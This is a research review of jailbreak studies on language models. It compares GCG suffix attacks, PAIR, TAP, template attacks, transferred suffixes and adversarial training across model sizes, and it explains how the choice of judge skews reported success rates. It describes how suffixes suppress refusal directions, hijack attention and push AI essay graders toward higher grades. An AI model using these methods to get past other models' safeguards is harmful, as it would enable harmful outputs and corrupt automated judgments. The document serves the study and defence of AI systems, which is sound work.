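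Even the ten extra contextual successes may not be due to the suffix. With no attack, the 70B model complied with nine contextual requests and the 7B model with three. If those requests also succeeded under GCG, the suffix added 59 successes on the larger model and 55 on the smaller. The judge's error rate on contextual answers is also about one in ten, as large as the gap. Greater ability may also contribute to the gap, because the judge does not count vague or very short answers as successes, and a larger model is probably better at using the passage that comes with the request.

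The other attacks show the same split. Over all 400 requests, the 70B model has a higher ASR than the 7B model in 14 of HarmBench's 16 text tests (15 attacks and the plain request). On the standard requests alone, its ASR is higher in five tests, lower in six and equal in five, so the overall count is weaker evidence for the claim than it looks.

### Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna

The evidence against the claim about alignment strength is stronger than the evidence against the claim about size. Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat share a pretrained model, but Meta put Llama 2 7B Chat through safety training and several rounds of manual red teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). Under plain GCG, its ASR is 32.5%, compared with 65.5% for Vicuna. The gap is wider on standard requests, at 34.5% compared with 90.0%. If "stronger alignment" means more safety training, the more strongly aligned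 model was much harder to attack.

This is the reverse of the M-Spoiler result, in which the pairing with Llama 2 was easier to mislead than the pairing with Vicuna. But HarmBench attacks each model directly and checks whether it carries out a harmful request, while the M-Spoiler experiment tested both models as partners in a classification task.

The comparison still doesn't isolate safety training. Vicuna was trained on conversations with models such as GPT-4, so it also differs from Meta's version in its data and training methods. Results for other models in HarmBench suggest that the amount of safety training is a poor guide to resistance. Baichuan 2's developers filtered its pretraining data, red-teamed it and used reinforcement learning with a reward for harmlessness, yet GCG succeeded 61.5% of the time on the 7B model, nearly as often as on Vicuna. Starling 7B was made by training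 OpenChat 3.5 further with reinforcement learning that rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. Its ASR under GCG was 66.0%, compared with 66.3% for the version of OpenChat in the benchmark.

### A 7B model trained against GCG

Mazeika and colleagues also built a model to resist suffixes. Their method, R2D2, is a form of adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs. The difficulty is that GCG is slow: it needed about 20 minutes on a high-end processor to produce one suffix for a 7B model. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 requests with suffixes and goes on improving them as the model changes. At each training step it takes eight from the pool, runs five steps of GCG on each, and then adjusts the model to reduce

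$$-\log\big(1 - p(y \mid x, s)\big) - \log p(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x, s)$$

where $x$, $s$ and $y$ are the request, suffix and target output, as before, and $y_{\text{refusal}}$ is a fixed refusal. The first term grows as the attacker's answer becomes more likely, and the second grows as the refusal becomes less likely. A third term, from ordinary training conversations, helps the model stay useful. To keep the pool varied, the method replaces a fifth of the suffixes every 50 steps. The whole run took 500 steps, or 16 hours on eight processors.

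R2D2, the adversarially trained 7B model, had an ASR of 5.5% under plain GCG, far below any of the Llama 2 models. Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model but no adversarial training, scored 69.5%. A model evidently doesn't need to be large to resist suffixes, but R2D2 covers only one size, so it can't show whether adversarial training works better at others.

R2D2 was much less effective against attacks unlike GCG. In PAIR and TAP, a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language until the target complies. PAIR succeeded 48.0% of the time on the R2D2 model and 58.8% on Zephyr, and TAP succeeded 60.8% and 66.5% of the time. Whether the R2D2 model or Llama 2 7B Chat is more strongly aligned therefore depends on the attack. GCG succeeded six times as often on Llama 2 7B Chat as on the R2D2 model, but PAIR and TAP each succeeded on Llama 2 7B Chat only 9.3% of the time.

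### Why ASRs from different papers don't line up

HarmBench's 37.5% for Llama 2 70B is not comparable to the similar 41% that plain GCG reached in the M-Spoiler experiment with the same model as partner, because the two figures measure different events and use different judges. Even when the attack and the target are the same, changing the judge alone can change the result severalfold.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, applied three judges to eight attacks, using 50 requests from AdvBench. For GCG, the results were:

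| Judge | Llama 2 7B (%) | Vicuna 7B (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 34 | 90 | 56 |
| Trained classifier | 4 | 36 | 32 |
| Language model with written criteria | 18 | 34 | 16 |

All three judges rank Llama 2 as a harder target than Vicuna, which makes HarmBench's ordering of the two more credible. But the gap ranges from 16 to 56 points depending on the judge. A reader who took the Llama 2 figure from a paper that used the first judge and the Vicuna figure from a paper that used the third would find no gap.

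The phrase search and the language model differed most on an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack's success rate was 96.0% by the phrase search and 2.7% by the language model. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor harmful help.

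Papers also test different requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that models complied between 31% and 52% of the time with no attack. Some of the prompts were harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with older judges, changing the number of tokens a model generates could shift the ASR by up to 30%. A trend with model size is therefore weak evidence unless it comes from within one study.

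### Newer tests of size

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 that make such comparisons disagree. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional*, put harmful requests inside published jailbreak templates, which are fixed texts that anyone can reuse. The attack success rate for Qwen2.5 was 70.8% at 0.5B, 51.2% at 7B and 12.6% at 72B. For Llama models, it fell from 65.6% at 1B to 17.4% at 70B.

These drops are steep, but the models differed in more than size. The small models ran locally in a compressed form, while the large ones ran on hosted services that may have their own filters. Sampling settings also differed, and the Llama models came from two generations. HarmBench included a similar attack that used jailbreak templates shared online, and its success rate on the first generation of Qwen rose with size, from 24.6% at 7B to 37.8% at 72B. Since the trend reversed between generations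 from the same developer, size itself is unlikely to be the cause.

In Pal's results, the larger Qwen2.5 model was safer mainly because it refused more requests to begin with. With no template, the 7B model complied with 8.8% of requests and the 72B model with 1.8%. The templates had a similar effect on both, multiplying the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 11 for the 7B model and 8 for the 72B model. Pal calculates that the average difference in this effect between small and large models would almost vanish if the judge wrongly counted just 1% of failures as successes and missed a tenth of the real successes.

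The clearest result in favour of the claim concerns DeepSeek's distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs. In *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, Pal, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the success rate of GCG, a suffix attack, rose from about 33% at 1.5B to 55% at 32B, a much larger rise than any in HarmBench. Because this result comes from one set of models with an unusual kind of training, it shows that exposure to suffixes can increase with size, but not that it usually does.

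*Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GCG on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models that could give an answer partway through their layers. GCG reduced its loss most easily on the full-depth models and had its highest success rate there. Extra layers may help a gradient-based search, which could make larger models more exposed. However, the effect was small for Llama 2, and a model cut off partway differs from a smaller model with its own safety training.

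Other work finds no steady trend with size, or finds that larger models are less vulnerable. *JailBound* (2026) reports that the middle sizes were the most vulnerable in three model families: 14B for Qwen2.5, 9B for Qwen3.5 and 12B for Gemma. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), average vulnerability fell from 0.784 at 150M parameters to 0.491 at 1B. The paper's main finding is that models with identical training break on different jailbreaks, so a study that tests one model per size with a few attacks may mistake a chance difference in training for an effect of size.

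The choice of judge can also reverse a trend within one study. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tried 250 handwritten prompts, without suffixes, on seven models from 3B to 14B. A language model labelled each answer as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused, and a simpler judge searched for refusal phrases. The success rates in percent were:

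| Model | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17.2 | 1.6 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4 | 0.4 | 40.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.0 | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26.0 | 2.0 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.2 | 1.2 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.8 | 1.2 | 39.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.0 | 8.8 | 39.6 |

Vulnerability did not consistently rise or fall with model size. By the first measure, larger models tended to be safer, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and ASR, but with only seven models this was not statistically significant ($p$ = 0.12). If only fully harmful answers count, the correlation calculated from the same table reverses to about +0.3, which is not significant either. The judge was Phi-4 14B, one of the seven models under test, and nobody had yet properly checked its labels against human ones. The phrase search missed refusals written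 with curly apostrophes, so it counted at least 49 refusals by Llama 3.1 8B as successful attacks.

### Frontier models

Developers rarely publish parameter counts for the most capable current models, so evaluators usually can't compare robustness with size, but they can compare it with capability. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing frontier model safeguards, Davies presented results from a public attack competition run with the company Grey Swan AI. Models that scored higher on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, were slightly harder to break. The relationship was weak, with capability accounting for about a tenth of the variation in robustness ($R^2$ = 0.097). Davies attributes the large recent gains in robustness to targeted investment by companies, such as extra robustness training and separate classifiers that detect harmful conversations.

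The UK government's AI Security Institute reached similar conclusions about safeguards in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers leading models released between 2022 and October 2025. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, safeguards are improving and protection varies between companies, but testers could still find a way around every system's safeguards. These results describe whole systems, including any classifiers around the model, so they reveal little about how exposed the model itself would be to a suffix. In February 2026 the institute published an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks (ones that work across many harmful requests) even against the best defended systems.

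## Model size and attacker effort: the study by Howe and colleagues

HarmBench applied the same attack effort to every model, so its results can't show whether a larger model takes more effort to break. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) separately varied the attacker's effort, the size of the model and the amount of defensive training.

Howe and colleagues used models from two families. Pythia is a research family of ten sizes, from 14M to 12B parameters, all trained on the same text of about 300 billion tokens. This makes it unusually useful for isolating the effect of size, although its models are weak by current standards. Qwen2.5 is much more capable, but its developers disclosed less about its training. The team tested Qwen2.5 sizes from 0.5B to 14B but lacked the computing power to test the larger ones, which go up to 72B, so the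 study provides no evidence at the 70B scale.

Six of the seven tasks are classification. For these, the team replaced the part of each model that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels, then fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples. The replacement slightly reduces the parameter count, so the smallest Pythia classifier has 7.6M parameters. The classifiers had to detect spam, judge whether an IMDB film review was positive, pick the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords matched, or say which of two words was longer. In the seventh task, StrongREJECT, the Qwen2.5 Instruct chat models receive harmful requests, and GPT-4o judges whether they answered.

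All three attacks are direct attacks that add a suffix to the prompt. RandomToken tries random ten-token suffixes until one works or the budget runs out. GCG also uses a ten-token suffix. BEAST builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time, keeping the seven most promising candidates at each step.

### Counting only what the attack changed

Howe and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model was right before it and wrong after it. On the refusal task, they therefore exclude every request that the model answered without a suffix.

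The rule matters because small models make more mistakes even without an attack. With no suffix added, the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model refused 55.6% of the harmful requests and the 14B model refused 98.1%. If every harmful answer counted as a success, a suffix with no effect would have a success rate of 44.4% on the small model and 1.9% on the large one. Under the study's rule, its success rate would be 0% on both.

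The comparison is probably still slightly unfair to the larger model. The 14B model has to keep refusing nearly all the requests, while the 0.5B model only has to keep refusing those it refused at first, which are probably the more blatant ones.

### Models without safety training

Larger Pythia classifiers were often harder to fool, but not on every task. On IMDB, GCG's median ASR fell from almost 100% for the 7.6M model to under 20% for the 12B model. On Spam, it was higher for the 6.7B model than for the 124M model, even though the larger model is more than fifty times the size. On the word-length task, size made no clear difference. The Qwen2.5 classifiers varied less. The larger ones seemed somewhat more robust on IMDB and on picking the more harmless conversation, but not on Spam.

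Reward models also show no consistent relationship between size and robustness. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three reward models from one series, with 1B, 3B and 8B parameters. The 3B model was generally the hardest to attack, but an attack that inserts sentences worked better as size increased.

Some of this inconsistency is chance. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a preliminary account of the same project, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia classifiers from several checkpoints (saved copies of a model) taken from the last 3% of pretraining. These copies should be nearly equivalent, yet their robustness varied widely. The choice of checkpoint and random seed could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size did, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase.

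Going from Llama 2 7B to 70B is also a tenfold increase in size, so a gap of a few points between the two models could be due to chance variation in training. But the checkpoint test only included models up to about 1B parameters, without safety training, so the variation among large chat models may be smaller or larger.

### Refusal in safety-trained models

The StrongREJECT result is the closest to the claim by Liu and colleagues because it comes from the only part of the study that tested safety-trained chat models, the Qwen2.5 Instruct models. With GCG, the attack success rate fell steadily as model size increased from 0.5B to 14B, so the larger models were less exposed to suffixes.

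Howe and colleagues believe that larger models learn more from the same amount of safety training, because they saw this when they trained classifiers against attacks. If they are right, size and alignment training each make the other more protective, which is the opposite of what the claim suggests.

But Howe and colleagues didn't test this explanation on the chat models, whose safety training they couldn't vary or inspect. The developers may have trained some sizes more thoroughly than others. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers also did somewhat better on the harmlessness task without any safety training, so part of the trend may have another cause. The trend also comes from only one model family, with one language model as the judge.

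In *Risk Under Pressure*, a second study of the same model family, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) also found that attacks succeeded less often on larger models. They ran ten steps of GCG on 200 HarmBench requests, and the success rate was 99% for Qwen2.5 Instruct 0.5B, 81% for 3B and 73% for 7B. However, they also counted requests that a model answered at the first step, before the search had changed the suffix, so the 0.5B model's 99% includes its ordinary failures to refuse.

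### What a fixed number of steps hides

Across models and attacks, Howe and colleagues found that the ASR rose smoothly as the attacker spent more compute. If $q$ is the ASR and $c$ the attacker's compute, the relationship is roughly

$$\log_{10}\frac{q}{1-q} = a\log_{10} c + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model, the task and the attack. The fraction on the left is the odds of success, and doubling the compute multiplies these odds by $2^a$. In most of the combinations they tested, $a$ was smaller for larger models, so extra compute gained the attacker less. There were exceptions, such as BEAST on the Spam task.

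Comparisons between model sizes therefore depend on whether the tester holds the number of steps or the compute constant. One step of GCG takes about ten times as much compute on a 70B model as on a 7B model, because every step runs the target many times. Suppose that $a$ is 1 and that 200 steps succeed half the time on both models. A tester who fixes the number of steps would call them equally exposed. But an attacker with only enough compute for 200 steps on the 7B model can run just 20 on the 70B model, which lowers the odds of success from 1 to 0.1, an ASR of about 9%.

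In the experiments, attacks on larger Pythia models without adversarial training took more steps as well as more compute. Attacks on the Qwen2.5 models took a similar number of steps at every size, so the larger ones were harder to attack mainly because each step took more compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues report similar figures. GCG needed 20 times more compute to reach a 50% success rate on the 7B model than on the 0.5B model, which is about 15 times smaller. If compute per step grows in proportion to model size, the attack on the larger model took only about 1.3 times as many steps.

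This protection is limited. With jailbreak templates, which need no search, the compute an attacker needed rose only by a factor of 2.8 over the same range of sizes, and the success rate after ten tries was still 94% at 7B. GCG doesn't need much compute at these sizes either. A run over all 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on a single graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request.

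### Adversarial training at different sizes

HarmBench included an adversarially trained model at only one size, 7B. Howe and colleagues adversarially trained Pythia classifiers of every size, and Qwen2.5 classifiers up to 7B, in repeated rounds. In each round they attacked 200 training examples, added the attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. Five rounds reduced the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds reduced it to below 5% for models of all sizes.

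Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But they needed more compute in total, because each round used more. Where they started with an advantage over smaller models, they kept it but didn't extend it.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used the published data from the Spam task to estimate how the compute and training examples needed for defense change with model size. For a model with $N$ parameters, the compute needed to bring GCG's ASR down to 10% grew as $N^{0.60}$, while the number of training examples shrank as $N^{-0.42}$. A model ten times larger would therefore need about four times the compute but only 38% as many examples. Pretraining the larger model takes ten times as much compute, so defending it takes a smaller share of the total.

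The exponent for compute is probably too low. To use similar amounts of compute at each size, Howe and colleagues scheduled 60 rounds for the smallest models and 5 for the largest, and strengthened the attacks more slowly over the longer schedules. Canale notes that this plausibly inflated the compute figures for small models. The four smallest sizes shared a schedule, but their exponent could be anywhere between −0.37 and 0.87, a range too wide to show whether the overall exponent is too low.

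Larger models were also more robust when the attacker moved the string. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia classifiers on suffixes and then inserted the adversarial tokens 90% of the way through the text. The large models kept most of their robustness, while the small ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. No model size reliably resisted a string placed at the start. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) found in *Beyond Suffixes* that GCG's jailbreak success rate also changed substantially when they tuned the tokens as a prefix or moved them at test time. A model that resists suffixes may therefore still be vulnerable to the same kind of string elsewhere in the prompt.

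One finding about model size reversed between versions of the study. In 2024, Howe and colleagues reported that training against random tokens helped only the larger models resist GCG. In the 2025 version, the smaller models gained more from this training, and GCG's attack success rate on them fell from above 95% to below 75%. The results may differ because the first test used 10 steps of GCG and the later one used 128.

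### When attacker and defender both double their compute

Howe and colleagues also measured how much compute an attacker needs to keep the ASR at 2% as the defender does more adversarial training. The attacker's required compute grows roughly as $d^{\,m}$, where $d$ is the defender's compute and $m$ is the slope of the line on a log-log plot. At $m = 1$, an attacker would have to double their compute each time the defender did. The measured slopes were below 1 for every model size.

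For example, if the slope is 0.5 and the defender doubles its compute, the attacker needs $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.4, times as much compute as before to keep the ASR at 2%. An attacker who also doubles their compute has more than enough, so the ASR rises. If both sides increase their compute a hundredfold, the attacker needs only ten times as much as before, and so has ten times the compute needed to keep the ASR at 2%.

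For the same amount of defensive compute, larger models took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, sufficiently large models with adversarial training could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

That is an extrapolation from classifiers with 12B parameters or fewer. It also compares two different uses of compute, since the defender trains each model once and the attacker must spend compute on every input. The slope was even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. These results concern adversarial strings, whereas attacks that fill a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour often work better on larger models.

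### GCG on a 20B model

Direct attacks on larger chat models are rare because they are expensive. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on models of 0.5B, 1B and 20B. They used AdvBench and a set of requests for harmful code, and scored the smaller models in two ways: by searching the answers for stock refusal phrases, and by asking GPT-4o whether they were harmful. These are the attack success rates in percent:

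| Model | AdvBench, no refusal phrase | AdvBench, GPT-4o | Coding, no refusal phrase | Coding, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct | 93.3 | 62.6 | 92.7 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 68.7 | 39.9 | 80.6 | 63.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | no result | 4.0 | no result | 12.3 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust to GCG. They suggest that in larger models the attacker's loss varies in a more complicated way across possible suffixes, which makes effective ones harder to find, but they didn't measure this.

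The three models come from different developers and differ in more than size. HarmBench found that robustness varied more between model families than between sizes. Only GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the agreeable opening that GCG aims for may have less effect on the rest of its response.

The low ASR may also reflect a weak search. Tan and colleagues gave every model 200 steps with 100 candidate suffixes per step, which they describe as a relatively small budget chosen to keep the computation feasible. Raising the ASR from 4.0% to 62.6% would multiply the odds of success by 40. Under the formula from Howe and colleagues, assuming it holds for chat models, this would take 40 times as much compute if $a$ is 1, but only about 6 times as much if $a$ is 2. Nobody has estimated $a$ for GPT-OSS, and Tan and colleagues report no longer searches, so we can't tell from their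 results whether the model is robust or the search was too short. The same search was three times as successful on the coding requests, so the model's resistance also depends heavily on the subject.

The small models may have complied with some harmful requests even without a suffix. GPT-OSS almost never did, but there is no such baseline for the other two models. In the study by Howe and colleagues, Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct complied with 44.4% of harmful requests before any attack. If it did the same on AdvBench, the suffixes overcame only about a third of its refusals, not 62.6%. AdvBench's requests are blunt, so its compliance without a suffix was probably lower there, but even a modest rate would narrow the gap between the models.

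*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) found a similar decline with size within one family, Google's Gemma, which avoids comparing models from different developers. But the researchers tuned only one suffix per configuration in their longer runs, so this decline may also reflect a limited search. They also marked the result for the smallest model, at 270M parameters, as unreliable because the attack had made its output incoherent. Their judge searched for set refusal phrases, so it could count incoherent output as a successful attack.

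### How much the judge changes the result

Tan and colleagues' two judges give results about 30 points apart on AdvBench for each of the small models, and the phrase search doesn't work on GPT-OSS, whose written reasoning rarely contains stock refusals. Comparing the 0.5B model's 93.3% with the 20B model's 4.0% mixes the two judges and gives a fall of 89 points. The fall under a single judge is 59 points.

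The choice of judge also affects the gap between the two small models. On coding requests, the phrase search puts Qwen2.5 0.5B above Llama 3.2 1B by 12 points. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gap is under 3 points, which is less than the variation between runs.

GPT-4o's figures are more realistic, but a language model can make a poor judge. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 answers from HarmBench's validation data. A judge's precision is the share of the answers it flags that people also call harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful answers that it flags. Together they determine the ASR that each judge would report on these answers, calculated here from Gao's figures:

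| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45 |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3 |

The three general-purpose models rarely flagged harmless answers, but they missed many harmful ones. An ASR of 4% from such a judge could be far too low. Gao didn't test GPT-4o, a stronger model that may miss far fewer. Missed answers could explain the decline in ASR with size only if GPT-4o also missed a larger share of harmful answers from GPT-OSS than from the small models. This is possible because GPT-OSS formats its output differently, but nobody has checked.

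False alarms cause the opposite problem, especially when an attack generates many answers and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. In an example from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported ASR had the lowest once the researchers corrected for the judge's precision.

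## Suffixes tuned on one model and tried on another

In the M-Spoiler comparison of model sizes, the suffixes were tuned on Qwen2 7B, so the Llama partners faced at most a transferred attack. A higher success rate with a larger partner could mean that larger models are more exposed to suffixes, or only that this partner reacts more like Qwen2.

### Essay graders from 7B to 405B

The closest counterpart to the M-Spoiler comparison is a study of models that score school essays. Yamamura and Ganguli (2024), in *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades*, tuned suffixes on Llama 3.1 8B, added them to the ends of essays, and checked whether other models gave higher grades. As in M-Spoiler, the models had to judge a text and the suffix came from a small model. But each model graded alone, so no second model could influence its verdict.

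GCG normally looks for a suffix that makes a chosen output likely. Graders use many output formats, so Yamamura and Ganguli targeted the model's internal state instead. They recorded Llama's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads, on about 1,500 essays per question. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the grade from the middle layer's activations, before the model writes any of its assessment. Predicted and actual grades had a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9. The formula gave them a direction in the activations that corresponds to the top grade, and they used GCG to search for 20-token suffixes that push the activations in that direction.

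The best suffix raised grades on essay questions outside the search, and on much larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. It consistently helped essays that already had fairly good grades and sometimes hurt weak ones. In all three pairs that Yamamura and Ganguli compared, it tended to raise grades less on the larger model:

| Smaller model | Larger model | Smaller gain in grades |
|---|---|---|
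| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | 405B |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | 72B |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Pro |

The paper plots the score changes essay by essay but does not quantify these gaps. With only three pairs, all would point the same way one time in four by chance. Part of the gap could also come from the original grades. If the larger models graded more generously before the suffix was added, it had less room to raise their scores. On a scale from 1 to 6, an essay with a 5 can gain only one point, while an essay with a 3 can gain three.

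Yamamura and Ganguli think the larger models' circuits probably differ from those of Llama 3.1 8B, the small model they tuned the suffixes on. If so, the larger models did better because they were less like the small one, and they might be just as easy to mislead with suffixes tuned on them. A direct attack on the 405B model would test this, but the researchers lacked the computing power to tune suffixes on large models.

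Whatever the explanation, this result makes it harder to attribute the M-Spoiler trend to the suffix, because this suffix, tuned on a small model, was somewhat less effective on larger ones.

### What a suffix does inside a model

The direction for high grades has a counterpart for refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues compared a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. The refusal direction at a given layer is the difference between the two averages:

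$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

Here each $a$ is the list of activations at the last token of one prompt, and $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Subtracting this direction from the activations makes a model refuse harmful requests less often, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. So a suffix could in principle prevent a refusal just by moving the activations away from $v$, whether or not the model treats it as an instruction.

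Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, located the part of the prompt where GCG suffixes have their effect. Chat models receive each message inside a template, which places a few tokens between the end of the suffix and the start of the reply. Attention carries information from earlier text to these tokens. The team took 1,000 successful jailbreaks of Gemma 2 2B and cut the attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. The attack almost always failed when they cut the link to the final template tokens, but only occasionally when they cut the link to another part. Copying the attention output at the final template tokens from a successful attack into a failed one usually made the failed attack succeed.

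They then measured how much each part of the prompt contributes at the last template token. If $Y$ is the total attention output there and $Y_T$ is the part that comes from a group of tokens $T$, the group's share is

$$D_T = \frac{\langle Y_T, Y\rangle}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

The numerator is large when the group's contribution is large and points the same way as the total. The shares of all tokens add up to 1, so a suffix with a very high share leaves little for the harmful request. GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the share of other suffixes, and the harmful request's share shrank.

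Suffixes with a larger share also tended to work on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55 at the layer where it was strongest. The correlation alone doesn't show that dominance causes the jailbreak, but Ben-Tov and colleagues also weakened the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's text to the final template tokens. The attack success rate fell from about 60% to 9% on Gemma 2 2B, 16% on Qwen2.5 1.5B and 24% on Llama 3.1 8B, while scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most 2.2 points.

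The comparison also included suffixes that were plain commands, such as an order to begin with a greeting or to cooperate fully. GCG suffixes dominated the final tokens far more than these commands did. This is some evidence against the idea that instruction following explains the effect, because a suffix that worked like a very persuasive instruction should look more like an instruction inside the model. The evidence is indirect because the team didn't vary how well a model follows instructions.

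A third account treats suffixes as carriers of features, meaning properties of the response, such as its format, that can override the request. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, learned suffixes from harmless questions whose answers were all poems or all numbered points. They added each suffix to 500 new harmless prompts, to see whether the answers took on the style, and to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench. The results in percent, with people judging the style and GPT-4 Turbo the harm, were:

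| Suffix and model | Harmless prompts answered in the style | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Poem, Llama 2 7B | 87.2 | 0.0 |
| Poem, Mistral 7B | 74.2 | 66.8 |
| Numbered points, Llama 2 7B | 86.8 | 67.8 |
| Numbered points, Mistral 7B | 88.6 | 88.3 |

The poem suffix changed Llama 2's style more than Mistral's, but Llama 2 still refused every harmful request. So a suffix can strongly affect a model's style without making it comply with harmful requests. Mistral has much less safety training and may have answered some of the requests even without the suffix.

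The numbered-points suffix got past Llama 2's safety training, even though the data used to create it contained nothing harmful. The team suspects that this format works because many harmful requests ask for step-by-step instructions. All the models in these tests had 7B or 8B parameters, so the results don't show whether larger models are more exposed.

### Which suffixes transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested which internal quantities predict whether a suffix will transfer. For each of four models with 1B to 13B parameters, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, producing 10,000 suffixes. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for 990,000 combinations per model. Llama 3 70B judged the answers, and a human check of 2,000 answers agreed with its judgments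 98.65% of the time.

Three of the quantities come from the refusal direction. The first, refusal connectivity, is how far a request's activations point along $v$ before the attacker adds a suffix. The suffix's push is how much it reduces this:

$$\text{push} = \langle a_{\text{request}}, v\rangle - \langle a_{\text{request + suffix}}, v\rangle$$

The third is the sideways shift, the size of the change at right angles to $v$. Ball and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with all three, which gave these coefficients:

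| Model | Refusal connectivity | Push | Sideways shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Vicuna 13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |

A positive coefficient means a higher value goes with more successful transfer. When the other quantities are at their averages, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 21 for Qwen2.5 3B and about 3 for Llama 3.2 1B. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one mattered much less, explaining under 5% of the variance on its own.

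The push's coefficient measures how closely success depends on it, not how often suffixes succeed, so the 1B model having the smallest coefficient doesn't show that larger models are more exposed. Suffixes transferred most often on Qwen2.5 3B and least often on Llama 3.2 1B, with the two larger models in between. The four models also come from different developers and went through different alignment training.

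Ball and colleagues also changed GCG to favour suffixes with a larger push. At the best of six settings, the success rate on Llama 3.2 1B rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. This suggests that the push helps to cause transfer, although the gain was small and stronger settings made the attack worse.

The study tested transfer between models only on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 3B. Suffixes tuned on Llama worked better on Qwen than suffixes tuned on Qwen did on Llama. The push predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but too few attacks succeeded in the other direction to find any predictor. Qwen, the larger model, was more exposed, which fits the claim about size. But Ball and colleagues describe Llama as the more strongly aligned of the two, so the result contradicts the claim about alignment.

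Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, also report that attacks transfer more easily from strongly aligned models to weakly aligned ones. They developed prompts with 13 attacks on four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B), then tried them on three target models (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B). GCG was not among the attacks. The most similar one, LLM-Adaptive, combines a written template with an automated search for tokens, and it had the highest average success rate on the target models, at 43%.

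Xu and colleagues calculate a transfer ratio by dividing the success rate on the target model by the success rate on the source model. For PAIR, Flip and DrAttack, three attacks that rewrite or rearrange the request, the average ratio is above 1, which would mean that the prompts worked better on models they were not written for. They suggest that a prompt can fail against a well-defended source and still succeed against a weaker target.

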